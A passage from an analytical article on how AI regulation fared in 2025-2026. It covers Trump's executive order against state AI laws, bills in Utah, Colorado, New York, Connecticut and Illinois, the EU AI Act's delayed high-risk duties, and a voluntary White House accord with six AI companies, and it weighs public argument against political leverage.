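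The intervention annoyed other Republicans, and more than 50 of the party's state lawmakers asked Trump to stop pressing states to abandon AI bills. In June Fiefia beat the sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in the primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Local issues may have decided the race, but opposing the White House on AI did not end Fiefia's career.

### Colorado, New York, Connecticut and Illinois

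Colorado was the only state whose law Trump criticised by name in his order. He wrote that the state's 2024 act against discrimination by AI might force models to "produce false results", but he gave no example. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over the act, and so did the Justice Department. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

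The retreat began before the lawsuits, though they may have hastened it. When Polis signed the original act in 2024, he warned that it might harm a growing industry, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed it until June 2026. Both events came before Trump's order. Here, then, the growth argument was among an official's stated reasons, and he seems to have believed it long before federal officials took an interest.

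New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

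Hochul presented the result as a common standard with California. The patchwork argument may have weakened the act even without a federal law, since a state can avoid a patchwork by copying another state's milder law. But she and the legislative leaders negotiated in private, and the public record doesn't show whether she cared about consistency, feared the industry, or thought the original fines were excessive. She signed the act despite Trump's order.

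In Connecticut, CCIA relied on the patchwork argument alone. It opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026, and in May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it anyway, Broadband Breakfast reported.

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July with its annual audits intact, despite TechNet's complaint about subjective judgements. The audits start in 2028, which gives companies time to prepare and opponents time to seek a federal law overriding them. The White House had said in March that states should not regulate AI development, but Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, had little reason to follow that position.

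### Europe's delay and a voluntary accord

The EU's AI Act was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027. For companies that build AI into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the deadline moved back by a year to August 2028. The amendment did not delay the act's separate duties for general-purpose models.

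The European Commission justified the delay partly on grounds of growth, which it described as competitiveness and simpler rules. A year earlier, the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, had described a turn towards deregulation in Europe and linked it to gains by right-wing parties and pressure from Trump. But the Commission also had a practical reason, because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. It first proposed to tie the new dates to the completion of those standards. The delay could have come from a wish to help industry or from a wish to avoid enforcing vague rules.

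In Washington, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, so no one can fine a company under it for dismissing its auditor, though Illinois might be able to impose such a fine from 2028. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, so the growth argument was part of the official message.

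The accord may make a binding law seem less urgent, or it may make one easier to pass by showing that companies can tolerate outside auditors. The six companies' response when Congress considers compulsory audits should provide some evidence about which is right.

### What happened to each measure

The third column gives the main arguments that officials or opponents used against the restrictions.

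| Measure | Outcome | Arguments used | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Failed, so state laws survived | Growth and China | Child safety, states' rights and threatened grants |
| Executive Order 14365 | In force, with no court ruling by late November 2026 | Growth and a race with unnamed adversaries | Presidents can't repeal state laws |
| White House framework | Not enacted | Growth and American dominance | Divisions within both parties |
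| FRONTIER Act | Pending, with preemption weakened | Innovation and American leadership | The election, and months of pressure from states |
| Utah HB 286 | Stopped | None in the memo | White House pressure |
| Colorado AI Act | Weakened and delayed | Growth and "ideological bias" | Lawsuits, and the governor's earlier doubts |
| New York RAISE Act | Passed, but weakened | Consistency with California | Private negotiations |
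| Connecticut SB 5 | Passed | Fragmented rules | A governor willing to ignore the industry |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed with audits | Subjective audits | A state government independent of the White House |
| EU high-risk duties | Delayed by 12 to 16 months | Growth | Late technical standards |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | Growth | Companies' wish to show restraint |

The argument that restrictions delay cures does not appear in Trump's order, the White House framework or the Utah memo. It may have influenced officials in private, but if it had been decisive, they would probably have used such an appealing reason in public.

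### Argument or access?

The AI Now Institute argues that a campaign to portray regulation as the enemy of innovation changed the terms of the debate. For example, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to him about the bill's effect on California's "innovation economy". The campaign did change how officials talked, but it is less useful for explaining which restrictions survived, because opponents used much the same language whether they won or lost.

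Comparing Utah with Connecticut suggests that leverage over decision-makers matters more than how opponents frame their argument. The White House gave Utah's legislators almost no argument, and the bill stopped. CCIA testified at a hearing and made a familiar argument to Connecticut's governor in a letter, but he signed the bill. CCIA lacked the leverage of a president, who can endorse a legislator's rival or, under the December order, threaten a state's broadband money.

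White House advisers and the largest technology companies got the moratorium through the House while few people were watching, but lost it in the Senate after governors, parents whose children had died and conservative broadcasters had made it widely known and unpopular. When opponents did weaken or stop restrictions, they mostly did so in private, as in New York, or before the public had heard much about them, as in Utah.

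Legislatures sometimes weaken or delay restrictions in open votes, as Colorado's legislature and the European Parliament did. Public attention seems to protect restrictions more than an open vote does, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws provokes anger more easily than a revised deadline for high-risk systems. Party may also explain the outcomes, since the bill that the White House stopped was in a Republican state, while Democratic governors signed laws in New York, Connecticut and Illinois.

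Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027, when he will be in the Utah Senate and far more people will know about the White House's opposition. If the bill passes in a recorded vote, that would suggest that attention matters more than access and leverage, but if it fails again without reaching a vote, that would strengthen the case that access and leverage matter more.
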